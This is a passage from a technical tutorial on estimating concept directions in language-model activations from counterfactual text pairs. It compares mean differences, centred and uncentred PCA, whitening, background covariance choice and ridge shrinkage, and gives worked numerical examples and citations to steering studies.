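Sood assumes that incidental changes average out over many pairs. Suppose one nuisance coordinate moves by +2 or −2 at random in each pair. Its average change over m pairs has a standard deviation of 2/√m, which is 0.2 for 100 pairs and 0.1 for 400. A second nuisance coordinate moves by +0.5 in every pair, so its average change is 0.5 for any number of pairs. The second change is a quarter the size of the first in each pair, but with more than 16 pairs it typically distorts the average more.

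Plain uncentred PCA would rank the random nuisance above a concept that moves by 1, as it did with length in the earlier example, because the nuisance contributes 4 to the average squared change however many pairs there are. Using 200 requests for different things is better than using 200 requests for a report, because the ±2 shift can then fall on different features in different pairs. If it is spread evenly over 20 perpendicular directions, each direction receives an average of 4/20 = 0.2, and the concept, which contributes 1, ranks first.

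A researcher can easily introduce a systematic nuisance by accident. Suppose they make comments toxic by adding insults, so that "I disagree with your plan" becomes "I disagree with your plan, you complete idiot", and every toxic version is longer than the original. Let the first coordinate of the activation be toxicity and the second be length. In ordinary texts, the two are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Each rewrite moves the activation by (1, 0.5).

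All the difference vectors are identical, so the mean difference, plain PCA and whitened PCA all give (1, 0.5) as the writing direction. This direction is about 27 degrees from the toxicity direction, and an edit along it would also change length. Whitening does improve the reading vector. Without whitening, the reading vector is also (1, 0.5), and two extra units of length raise a harmless comment's score as much as one extra unit of toxicity would. With whitening, the reading vector is proportional to (1, 0.125), and it takes eight extra units of length to match one unit of toxicity.

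The better remedy is to change the pairs. If half of the toxic versions are shorter than the originals ("Your plan is idiotic"), length changes by −0.5 in those pairs and the mean difference becomes (1, 0). Toxicity then accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the squared change, so plain PCA finds it too. Padding the harmless versions also works, provided the padding varies, because a stock phrase such as "as I said before" would introduce a new systematic nuisance.

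Correcting for length statistically is less useful here. A researcher could regress the difference vectors on the change in length and keep the part that remains when length doesn't change. But if every rewrite adds exactly four tokens, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of toxicity.

### Label words in a template

In pairs about truth, a systematic nuisance is often part of the design. One text might be a statement followed by the word "true", and the other the same statement followed by "false". These two words move the activation differently whatever the statement. Write a for the shift due to the words and t for the shift due to truth:

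δ = a + t if the statement is true

δ = a − t if the statement is false

With equal numbers of true and false statements, the mean difference is a, which captures the label words and nothing about truth. If a = (3, 0) and t = (0, 1), plain uncentred PCA also ranks the label-word direction first, because it accounts for 9 of the 10 units of mean squared length.

Collin Burns and three co-authors dealt with this problem in contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding truth in activations without knowing which statements are true. They normalised the activations separately for each label, subtracting the mean and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Subtracting the two means removes a from every difference, which in the example leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The division is a crude form of whitening that ignores correlations.

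CCS then looks for a score that gives the two members of a pair opposite answers (consistency) and avoids answers near the middle (confidence). Simpler analyses of the same normalised differences did almost as well. CCS had a mean accuracy of 71.2%, linear discriminant analysis 69.8%, and the first principal component 69.2%, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points. The algebra helps to explain why. Let X and Y be the scores of the two members, each with mean zero after normalisation. Then

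Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, and the last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs. PCA maximises this variance, so it already favours confidence and consistency. CCS also learned a threshold for its score, while the other two methods used zero, which may explain some of the remaining gap. The choice of algorithm made little difference once the pairs were well constructed and normalised.

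The same normalisation would remove the signal from the politeness pairs, because politeness rises in every pair, as consistently as a label word changes. Normalising each side suits designs in which the concept difference changes sign from pair to pair while the difference due to template words keeps the same sign.

Label words can also contaminate a contrast less directly. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve a model's judgment of whether one sentence follows from another. If the model's failures are mostly in one class, a contrast between successes and failures mainly captures the difference between the labels "entailment" and "contradiction". PCA did not prevent this. Adding the first component of the contrasts to the activations reduced accuracy on entailment to 44.2%. Possible remedies include balancing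 successes and failures within each class, removing the directions that produce the label words in the output, and swapping the labels in the template.

### Layer, token position and pooling

Sood suggests either estimating a subspace at each layer or joining the activations from several layers into one long vector. Whitening the joined vector can take a lot of memory and data. Joining all 32 layers of LLaMA-2 gives a vector of 131,072 numbers, whose covariance matrix has 17 billion entries and needs more than 131,072 background activations to be invertible. Estimating separate subspaces takes less memory and data, and makes it possible to compare layers. That comparison should use new pairs, because the best of 32 layers on the original pairs may have ranked first by chance.

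Activations are usually read at the last token, but they depend partly on what that token is. The curt request ends in a full stop and the polite one in a question mark, so part of the difference between their activations comes from punctuation. Adding the same closing words to both texts reduces this effect.

The alternative is pooling, which usually means averaging the activations over all positions. Pooling makes the result depend less on any one token, but it can dilute the concept. Each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the two texts have identical activations until the first token that differs. If two ten-token texts differ only in the last token, nine of the ten differences are zero, and the average is a tenth of the difference at the last position.

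In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested these choices for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. They used three chat models with seven to nine billion parameters and 20 targets. Eleven targets were things to mention, such as cats or coffee, and seven were styles, such as happy or full of emoji. The other two were refusing to answer and talking nonsense. They built vectors from 16 prompts per target, using up to five methods, including the mean difference and centred PCA on the differences. None of the methods used whitening. They then added each vector to the model's activations while it answered generic questions. An answer counted as a success if another language model judged that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

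Only the source text and the way of reading it varied. The success rates, averaged over models, methods and the four kinds of target, were:

| Source text | Last token | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

The best activations came from the last token before the model began to answer, and the worst came from answers that already displayed the behaviour. Each source's score is its best result from a search over layers and strengths, which inflates it. But when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, the best source still beat the worst by 20 to 29 points. The search covered four depths per model, so it provides little evidence about which layer to prefer.

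Ye and colleagues think steering works best with activations from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. They tested this on 16 tasks with short answers, such as giving an antonym, where the model has little left to do once the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer steered far better than activations averaged over a text that included the answer.

They also ran PCA on differences between activations taken just before the target behaviour, then removed the first component from vectors built from texts that included answers. For vectors built from the instruction, question and answer together, success fell by 22 points in Gemma, 19 in Qwen and 8 in Llama. Removing a random direction from a vector of more than 3,000 numbers would hardly have changed it, so the component mattered. Still, roughly 60% of the original success remained, so this component doesn't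 account for everything useful in those vectors.

Another experiment by Ye and colleagues shows the value of closely matched pairs. Just before an answer, the activation reflects the target as well as the question and any opening words of the reply. They subtracted the activation for the same question and opening words without the instruction and examples that set the target. This raised success by 14 to 26 points for mean-based methods and by 9 to 12 points for PCA, compared with subtracting activations for neutral prompts that had the same format but different content.

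All of these results concern steering, and the best position for steering may not be the best for measurement. When measuring the politeness of letters people have already written, the natural place to read activations is the end of the letter.

### Checks before PCA

The simplest check, which needs no activations, is to compute each pair's change in length, sentiment and topic scores, and look at both the average change and its spread. Sood's check for nuisances correlates these changes with the pairs' scores on the estimated directions, so it can reveal a nuisance that varies from pair to pair but misses a constant one. If every toxic version is four tokens longer, for example, the change in length doesn't vary and can't correlate with anything.

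She can also fit a linear formula that predicts the change in length from the difference vector δ. With 200 pairs and 4,096 numbers per vector, the formula can usually fit any nuisance perfectly, so only its accuracy on held-out pairs is informative.

Liu and colleagues found that each concept's difference vector aligned with the weights of a linear classifier for the same concept, and much less with the weights for other concepts. Using the same word pairs for both could have inflated the alignment, so they computed the mean difference from one half of the pairs and trained the classifier on the other half. They also trained classifiers on randomly permuted labels as a null baseline. In models from the Pythia and LLaMA-2 families, the difference vectors still aligned with the classifiers trained on the other half of the pairs, but not with those trained on permuted labels.

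They then built pairs for eight new contrasts, including good and bad, authentic and fake, and dangerous and harmless, and saw the same pattern. They conceded that these pairs may not be perfect counterfactuals.

Neither the split nor the null baseline can detect a nuisance feature that varies systematically with the concept. If the German word is capitalized in most pairs, that will be true in both halves, so part of the agreement between the mean difference and the classifier will come from capitalization. Permuting the labels breaks their link to both capitalization and language, so the agreement will look just as strong relative to the baseline.

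A useful baseline is a set of pairs that differ in wording but not in the concept, such as two equally curt requests for the same report. If these pairs yield the same leading directions as the real pairs, those directions probably reflect wording. Randomly swapping the members of each real pair doesn't provide a null baseline for uncentred PCA, because a swap only changes the sign of δ, which leaves δδᵀ unchanged.

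Holding out whole templates is a harder test than splitting the pairs at random. Suppose 200 pairs come from ten templates, with 20 pairs each. A random half will almost certainly include every template, so any quirk of a template appears in both halves. It is better to set one template aside before running PCA, estimate the subspace from the other nine, score the 20 held-out pairs, and repeat this for each template. As a related check, Sood suggests estimating a subspace for each template or subject area and measuring how much the subspaces differ.

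A nuisance shared by all ten templates would pass both tests, so at least one template should reverse the likely nuisances. For example, it could pair the polite "The report by Friday, please" with the longer and ruder "I expect you to have that report on my desk by Friday".

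## Pooling the differences by their mean or by principal components

After building and checking the pairs, a researcher has to reduce the m difference vectors to a few directions. She can average them, run PCA on them directly, or subtract their mean and then run PCA. These three methods can give quite different directions from the same pairs.

### The shared shift and the spread around it

Write δ̄ for the mean difference and C for the covariance of the differences:

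C = [(δ₁ − δ̄)(δ₁ − δ̄)ᵀ + … + (δ_m − δ̄)(δ_m − δ̄)ᵀ] / m

Each product multiplies out to δδᵀ − δδ̄ᵀ − δ̄δᵀ + δ̄δ̄ᵀ. Averaging over the pairs turns δδᵀ into M, the matrix that uncentred PCA works from, and the other three terms into −δ̄δ̄ᵀ. So C = M − δ̄δ̄ᵀ, or

M = δ̄δ̄ᵀ + C

The term δ̄δ̄ᵀ represents the shift that the pairs share, and C represents their spread around it. Uncentred PCA uses both terms, while centred PCA uses only C.

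The four differences in the length example, (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (−3, 1), average to (0, 1), the politeness axis. Subtracting this mean leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so centred PCA returns length and loses politeness. Whitening made uncentred PCA work in this example, but it can't do the same for centred PCA, because centring turns the whitened differences (±0.6, 1) into (±0.6, 0). Centring removes more of the politeness change when that change is more even across pairs.

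Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out that centred PCA has no first component if all the differences are identical.

Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the best single vector for turning one member's activation into the other's, in mean squared distance. This follows from the decomposition. For any fixed vector v, the average of |δ_b − v|² is |δ̄ − v|² plus the trace of C, and only the first term depends on v, so the average is smallest when v = δ̄. Uncentred PCA solves a different problem, because it fits each pair with its own multiple of a shared direction. In the length example, adding (0, 1) to every curt activation leaves an average squared error of 9, while using the best multiple of (1, 0) for each pair leaves an error of 1. PCA's direction fits the differences better even though it represents the wrong concept.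 The theorem covers only distance, so the edit that moves activations closest to their counterparts may not have the largest effect on behaviour.

If the researcher uses the mean, whitening changes only the reading vector, from δ̄ to Σ⁻¹δ̄. The writing direction is δ̄ either way.

### A nuisance or a second facet

Suppose the first number in the example stood for warmth instead of length. Two of the polite versions are friendly ("Would you be a dear and send me the report?") and two are more distant than the curt originals ("I should be obliged to receive the report"). The four difference vectors could be the same as before, but the spread in the first number would now be part of politeness, so the concept subspace should be the whole plane.

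The differences are identical in these cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. The background doesn't help either, because it shows how much the first number varies but not what it means. Baseline pairs that hold politeness fixed can help. If the members of those pairs also differ along the first axis, at least part of the spread is nuisance variation.

### Signs

Swapping the texts at random within pairs doesn't affect M, but it shrinks the mean towards zero, so centring has little left to remove. Averaged over all possible random swaps, the covariance of the differences is

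(1 − 1/m)M

With 100 pairs, centred PCA therefore keeps 99% of M on average, including the shared shift.

In representation engineering, Zou and colleagues randomised the order within pairs, and Nguyen and Leng (2025) follow them in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. With few pairs, the result depends on which ones are swapped. Swapping the first two of the four pairs makes the mean zero and preserves M. Swapping the first and third gives (−3, −1), (−3, 1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1), and centring then happens to remove length and leave politeness. The effect was small on a real task with six pairs, where PCA's accuracy had a standard error of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points over repeated runs.

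Software can obscure whether the differences are centred before PCA. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering toolkit, offers a "Center PCA" that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations. This leaves δ/2 and −δ/2, which have mean zero and covariance M/4 over all pairs, so despite its name the method is uncentred PCA on the differences. Its "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the differences directly. Standard PCA routines subtract the mean, so running one on consistently ordered differences removes their shared shift.

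*EasySteer* chooses a component's sign after PCA by comparing the two classes' average scores along it, which is equivalent to checking the sign of vᵀδ̄. If this value is near zero, neither direction along the component may correspond to the concept. In the length example, plain PCA's first component is perpendicular to the mean difference, so neither end of it means "more polite".

One method in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) centres the differences, aligns the signs of the leading components, combines them in proportion to their variance and scales the result to the length of the mean difference. For the four pairs, the resulting vector would have that length but point along the wrong axis.

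A wrong sign can also make PCA look worse than it is. Nguyen and Leng steered LLaMA-2 7B with vectors meant to make the next word more female or to capitalise it, and both PCA vectors pushed in the opposite direction. Reversing them might have fixed both, but it would not have fixed PCA's French-to-Spanish vector, which should not have affected the capitalisation of "king" but did.

### Scaling each difference to unit length

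A difference vector that is twice as long counts twice as much in the mean and four times as much in M. Suppose nine pairs each give the difference (0, 1), and a tenth, whose rewrite went badly wrong, gives (10, 1). The mean is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the politeness direction (0, 1), and the first uncentred component is 84 degrees from it. If the researcher first scales every difference to length 1, the mean is 6 degrees away and the first component is less than 1 degree away.

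In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) had to scale each vector to unit length when working with a model that generates particle collisions. Their vectors were gradients, which show how a small change in the activations would alter a particle's mass, rather than differences between texts. The gradients' lengths spanned about four orders of magnitude, so a few collisions dominated the result before scaling.

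Nguyen and Leng derive a mean of unit-length differences from a statistical model. They assume that the scaled differences x_b scatter around the true direction v with a density proportional to exp(κvᵀx), where κ sets how tightly they cluster. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions. The log-likelihood is κvᵀ(x₁ + … + x_m) plus a constant, so the best estimate of v points along the sum of the x_b. In the original activation space, the estimate is proportional to

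δ₁/‖Ψδ₁‖ + … + δ_m/‖Ψδ_m‖

where Ψ is either the identity or a whitening matrix. Whitening therefore changes only the weight of each pair. Both versions gave directions close to the plain mean, especially from the middle layers onwards, and PCA's direction was much less similar. However, the whitening matrix came from the model's vocabulary vectors rather than from background activations, and it stretched all directions by similar amounts. The close agreement says little about whitening with a covariance that is far from uniform.

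When a rewrite barely changes the politeness, the pair's difference vector is short and mostly reflects incidental changes in wording. Scaling gives that vector as much influence as one from a pair with a clear change in politeness. Scaling also discards the typical size of the change, which a researcher would need to choose the strength of an edit.

### Concepts with several values

When a concept has more than two values, as language does, each pair becomes a family, such as the same request in English, French and Spanish. The researcher subtracts the family's mean activation from each member's activation, which removes what the three versions share. With two values, this subtracts the pair's midpoint.

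She then averages the centred activations for each language over all families. The three averages sum to zero, so they span at most two dimensions. In general, the averages for a concept with q values span at most q − 1 dimensions. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this number in their definition of a concept subspace in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*.

The concept may need fewer than q − 1 dimensions. The seven days of the week can span up to six dimensions, but they need only two if they lie on a circle. Three levels of formality might lie along a single line. PCA on the centred activations can also return more than q − 1 directions, because individual families scatter around the averages just as individual pairs scatter around δ̄. The extra directions might reflect a difference in how French affects legal and casual requests, or they might be nuisances.

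Choosing one value as a reference is simpler but distorts the result. Suppose the averages for the three languages form an equilateral triangle. If we subtract English from the other two, the differences have three times as much squared length along the axis from English to the midpoint of French and Spanish as along the axis from French to Spanish. PCA would rank the English axis first, although the three averages are spread equally along both axes. Subtracting the family mean avoids this, provided every family contains every language.

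### Comparisons of the mean with PCA

Researchers have compared the mean with PCA several times, but they applied PCA to different things. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison, with 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma-2. They scored detection by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, another language model graded the output from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction.

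| Comparison | Input to PCA | Mean | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im and Li, steering seven behaviours | Paired differences, centred | 75% | 53% |
| Nguyen and Leng, judging truthfulness | Paired differences in random order | 62.3% (unit-length version) | 60.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, detection | Differences between randomly paired activations | 0.942 | 0.712 |
| Wu and colleagues, detection | Activations with the concept, centred | 0.942 | 0.652 |
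| Wu and colleagues, steering | Differences between randomly paired activations | 0.239 | 0.127 |
| Wu and colleagues, steering | Activations with the concept, centred | 0.239 | 0.105 |

The mean difference worked best for every behaviour Im and Li tested, including refusing requests and accepting correction. Their plots for accepting correction show the two kinds of answer well separated along the mean difference but not along the PCA direction, as one would expect if centring had removed the shared shift. Part of the gap may instead have arisen because PCA steered too weakly. Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to length 1 and tried multipliers only up to 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length.

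The gap is much smaller in Nguyen and Leng's test, where the random order preserved most of the shared shift. On five other sets of questions, their unit-length mean led by between 0.3 and 5 points on average. One study measured steering and the other measured reading, so something other than centring could explain the contrast.

*AxBench* doesn't test counterfactual pairs at all. One of its PCA methods uses no differences, only the activations of texts that contain the concept. The other draws two activations at random from texts with and without the concept and subtracts them. Before scaling to unit length, the second moment of such differences is twice the covariance of all the activations. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, that is

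2Σ_w + ½ΔΔᵀ

where Δ is the difference between the class means and Σ_w the covariance within classes. The concept has to compete with twice the ordinary variation in topic and wording, which good pairs would have cancelled. The result is a strong argument for the mean when texts are unmatched, but it says little about PCA on matched pairs. (In the same study, prompting scored 0.894 for steering, far above either method.)

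PCA has also outperformed the mean difference. With the two edits matched in size, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases using a PCA direction and 11.2% using the mean difference. PCA also did better from Chinese to English. The paper warns against generalising from one model and one language pair.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared both methods on a wider range of tasks in three models in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Their version of representation engineering subtracts the average activation without the concept from each activation with it, then takes the top singular vector. This keeps the shared shift, but also the ordinary variation between texts. The mean beat this method in at least nine of 12 settings. However, PCA on the target's own centred activations beat the mean in at least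 seven, although a similar method came last of the three in *AxBench*. This may be because Xenos and colleagues chose the number of components separately for each concept, whereas Wu and colleagues used only the first component in *AxBench*.

The ranking of methods can change even within one task. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) compared PCA on differences with linear classifiers for detecting false statements that a model had made up. On question answering, PCA reached 77% and logistic regression 93%. When they applied the same directions to a more general set of texts, PCA reached 80% and logistic regression 71%.

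### How consistent the differences are

Before choosing between the mean and principal components, a researcher can measure the cosine between each difference vector and the mean. For differences scaled to unit length, the average cosine equals the length of their mean, and its square is the share of M that comes from the shared shift. In the length example, whitening raises the cosine from 0.32 to 0.86.

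Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether this average cosine predicts how well the mean difference steers. They used six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability by how fast the model's preference for the desired answer grew with the strength of the edit. Across the models, the correlation between steerability and the average cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. In artificial data with a known true direction, the average cosine had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well the mean difference recovered that direction.

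The steering experiments used only the mean, so a low cosine predicts that the mean will steer poorly but doesn't show that PCA would do better. The spread of the cosines also matters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* treats a wide spread as a sign that the pairs' differences point in different directions. An average of 0.5 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.5, or that half are near 1 and half near 0. In the second case, the pairs may contain two different changes, which are worth examining separately.

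A low share for the shared shift is less worrying if the differences vary around their mean in many directions, because then no single direction is likely to rank above the mean difference.

Evidence on this comes from *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, which examined seven targets, including sycophancy and humour, in three models. It used conceptors, which are soft filters built from a covariance matrix, to compare the spread of the paired differences with that of the activations showing the target. The differences spread over more dimensions in all 21 combinations of model and target. The covariance of a difference between activations U and V helps to explain this:

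Cov(U − V) = Cov(U) + Cov(V) − Cov(U, V) − Cov(V, U)

Suppose U and V share one topic coordinate with variance 9 and each have four independent coordinates with variance 1. The topic accounts for 9/13, or 69%, of the variance in U. Taking the difference U − V cancels this dominant direction and leaves the variance spread evenly over four directions, with variance 2 in each.

According to the paper, this wide spread is not evidence that steering with paired differences works. It also doesn't show how many of the directions belong to the target. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the estimated number of dimensions the differences occupy correlated only weakly with steerability, at 0.16 to 0.39.

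### Choosing and combining the two

The mean is usually enough when a concept has two values and every pair changes it in the same way. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) chooses it over PCA as "simpler and well-supported". PCA is needed when the concept changes sign from pair to pair, as truth did in Schouten and Bloem's affirmations and denials. It is also useful for concepts with several values or facets, if the researcher can check what the extra directions contain.

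Variation in the activations can also help remove an unwanted topic from a mean. Xenos and colleagues built steering vectors from examples of which about 90% came from one topic. The resulting vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction and a steering score of 0.306, compared with 0.565 when the topics were balanced. They then projected the vector onto directions along which the target's activations varied more than those of other concepts. The cosine with the topic direction fell to 0.07 and the score rose to 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by deleting the known topic direction. Their filter subtracts one matrix from another instead of whitening, and their texts were not counterfactual pairs.

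A researcher who wants several directions can also use the whitened mean difference, scaled to length 1, as the first column of V. She then subtracts from every whitened difference its component along that column and takes the remaining k − 1 columns from an SVD of the residuals. Unlike uncentred PCA, this procedure guarantees that the subspace contains the mean difference, so erasure removes it completely.

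## Whitening against a background and the evidence for it

Whitening doesn't change the concept subspace if a researcher keeps every direction that the difference vectors span. Mapping the whitened directions back with Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling, so the writing directions span the same space as the original differences. If she keeps only a few directions, whitening affects the subspace by changing which ones rank highest. It changes the reading vectors however many directions she keeps.

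The same holds for labelled texts. Naowarat and colleagues compare LEACE with an estimator that uses the covariance between activations and labels without whitening. The two subspaces are algebraically identical because both are the span of those covariances. The methods differ only in their projections, which are oblique for LEACE and orthogonal for the other estimator.

### Why activations need rescaling

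Activations are anisotropic, meaning they vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) cite several studies in which a few coordinates dominate the variance.

Suppose that 10 of a model's 4,096 directions have a variance of 100 each and the other 4,086 have a variance of 0.1 each. The ten account for 71% of the total variance. A change of wording that moves an activation by 0.2 standard deviations along one of the ten shifts it by 2 units, while a change in politeness of 3 standard deviations along one of the low-variance directions shifts it by 0.95 units. PCA without whitening ranks directions by squared shift, so it places wording, at 4, above politeness, at 0.9. Whitening rescales each shift to standard deviations, so the squares become 0.04 for wording and 9 for politeness, and politeness ranks first.

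Anisotropy also distorts comparisons between directions. If three coordinates have variances of 100, 1 and 1, the directions (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, almost entirely because of the first coordinate. Whitening turns them into (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.5. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses whitened cosines for this reason, with a separate covariance matrix for each layer.

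Whitening is common in interpretability. Feucht's *Covariance and Whitening Self Explanation* lists LEACE and ROME (a method for editing the facts a model has stored) among the work that uses it. Methods differ in the matrix they whiten with, and this choice can determine the result.

### Choosing the background

| Source of Σ | What whitening discounts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Variation across all kinds of writing | It may not vary in ways that the pairs do |
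| Texts like those in the pairs | Variation within the setting of the study | The concept may be common in them |
| Texts with one value of the concept | Variation that the concept doesn't cause | It needs labels and ignores how texts with the other value vary |
| The pairs themselves | Variation across the pairs, including the concept | Half the texts have the concept, and there are few of them |
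| The model's vocabulary vectors | Variation across words | It doesn't measure how activations vary |

The background is usually generic text, but the token positions at which its activations are read also matter. Suppose a researcher reads them only at full stops. The activations will then hardly vary along the direction that separates a full stop from a question mark. Because the curt request ends in a full stop and the polite request in a question mark, whitening would greatly magnify the difference in punctuation. Reading the background at question marks as well would prevent this.

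Background texts similar to those in the pairs give a more relevant measure of ordinary variation. If the pairs are letters, for example, computer code in the background doesn't help measure how much letters vary in length or formality.

A researcher can also restrict the background to one value of the concept. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) does this with tabular data rather than activations. It looks for small changes that would move an item from class 0 to another class, and whitens with the covariance of class 0 alone. For politeness, the background could be curt texts, so that a concept coordinate of 2 would mean two standard deviations from the average curt text. If polite texts vary differently, she could average the covariance of the curt texts and that of the polite texts, as Fisher's discriminant does.

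*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) similarly keeps counterfactuals out of the background. It studies models that predict how an environment changes, and computes the whitening only from factual states in 411 units of data reserved for fitting. It leaves the whitening fixed during testing, so the test data can't influence the scale used to measure them.

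The choice of square root doesn't affect the concept subspace. Any matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ whitens the activations and differs from Σ^(-1/2) only by a rotation. The singular vectors rotate too, but mapping them back to the original activation space cancels the rotation.

### A background that contains the concept

The top whitened directions span the concept only if the ratio of change within pairs to ordinary variance is larger for every concept direction than for every nuisance direction. Zhang and colleagues need the corresponding assumption to prove that their method finds the right nuisance subspace.

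A background that often contains the concept can break this condition. Take a change whose whitened squared length is s when the background doesn't vary in the concept. If half the background texts have the concept, the variance along that change rises from 1 to 1 + s/4. The whitened squared length falls to

s / (1 + s/4)

Suppose politeness consists of deference and warmth, and the pairs change deference by 6 standard deviations and warmth by 2. The squared lengths of these changes are 36 and 4. If half the background texts are deferential and half, independently, are warm, whitening reduces the squared lengths to 3.6 and 2, so the ratio between them falls from 9 to 1.8. A change of 2 standard deviations in text length keeps its squared length of 4, because the background's variation in text length hasn't changed, and it now ranks above both parts of politeness.

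For a concept present in a share p of the texts, p(1 − p) replaces the 1/4. The 36 then falls to about 13 when p is 5%, but only to about 26.5 when p is 1%. A concept that is rare in ordinary text therefore does less damage, and a researcher can measure how common it is before choosing the background.

The problem is with ranking. With a single mean difference, adding more of the concept to the background changes the reading vector's length but not its direction, as the comparison with Fisher's discriminant showed.

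*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* uses a background of this kind to compute its whitened cosines. Half of the background's 600 prompts are harmful requests from HEx-PHI, and the other half are ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Any direction that separates harmful from ordinary requests therefore has extra variance in the background, and whitening shrinks that direction.

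### The unembedding matrix as a background

Park and colleagues whiten with a matrix that involves no texts. At its last step, a language model scores each token w in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation h with a fixed vector γ_w. These vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix. The probability of the next token is proportional to

exp(hᵀγ_w)

Multiplying every γ_w by an invertible matrix A and every h by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves all the dot products the same. The model's predictions therefore don't change, but the lengths and angles of the vectors do. This means we have no reason from training to regard ordinary perpendicularity as meaningful, so Park and colleagues look for another criterion.

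They start from concepts that can vary independently, such as language and sex in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions for such concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Knowing that a word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They draw from the vocabulary instead of ordinary text because French texts might happen to be mostly about men. This choice is meant to address the earlier problem with business letters, where a background can't separate how a model stores two concepts from how people combine them.

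Under this assumption, one inner product with the required property is

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the vocabulary vectors. It is not the only one. The derivation leaves d scales free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1, saying that they have no principle for the choice.

They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concepts that can vary independently were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but most were also nearly perpendicular under the ordinary one, which surprised them. The causal inner product still helped in particular cases. Under the ordinary product, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and whitening reduced the overlap. Whitening also revealed an overlap between English–French and French–German, which makes sense because both involve French. In Gemma-2B, the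 ordinary product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal one still worked. How much whitening helps with vocabulary vectors evidently depends on the model.

Applying this inner product to activations requires a change that is easy to miss. Vocabulary vectors act as reading vectors, because the model takes their dot products with activations. To bring the two into one space, Park and colleagues multiply vocabulary vectors by Cov(γ)^(-1/2) but activations by Cov(γ)^(1/2). They get the direction for an edit from the average vocabulary difference γ̄ with

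Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄

Adding this male-to-female direction after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In their tests, it made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing how likely "King" was relative to "king". Replacing Σ with Cov(γ) in the recipe for activations would be a different calculation, and their theorems don't support it. They also say that their work doesn't address the activations of intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for concept subspaces.

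### Noise in the quiet directions

Whitening divides by the background's standard deviation along each direction, so it magnifies anything along a direction where the background hardly varies. Suppose the differences contain an error of 0.1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a real shift of 5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1. Whitening turns the error into 10 and leaves the shift at 5, so the error ranks first.

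Two ordinary activations would typically differ by only 0.014 along the quiet direction, so an error that large means either that the pairs vary in a way the background doesn't, as with the question mark, or that the background has too few texts and the standard deviation estimated from it is too small.

The usual remedy is to add a constant τ, called a ridge, to every eigenvalue of Σ. With τ = 0.1, the variances become 0.1001 and 1.1. After whitening, the error is then 0.32 and the real shift is 4.8.

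Too large a ridge undoes the whitening. As τ grows, Σ + τI becomes nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and the result approaches plain PCA. In the earlier length example, the variances were 25 for length and 1 for politeness, and the average squared changes were 9 and 1. Politeness ranks first only if

1 / (1 + τ) > 9 / (25 + τ)

which requires τ to be below 2. Any larger ridge puts length first again.

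The right τ also depends on the scale of the activations. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* uses 0.001 for activations, and Acharya and colleagues use 0.1 for vocabulary vectors, but neither number would have the same effect in a model whose activations were ten times larger. Shrinkage avoids this by mixing Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix that has the same average variance:

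(1 − a)Σ + a · (average eigenvalue of Σ) · I

With a = 0.1, the error in the two-direction example becomes 0.45 and the real shift becomes 5.1. A researcher can choose a or τ by how well the resulting subspace separates held-out pairs. With either, she should use the adjusted matrix in every step of the recipe so that P remains a projection.

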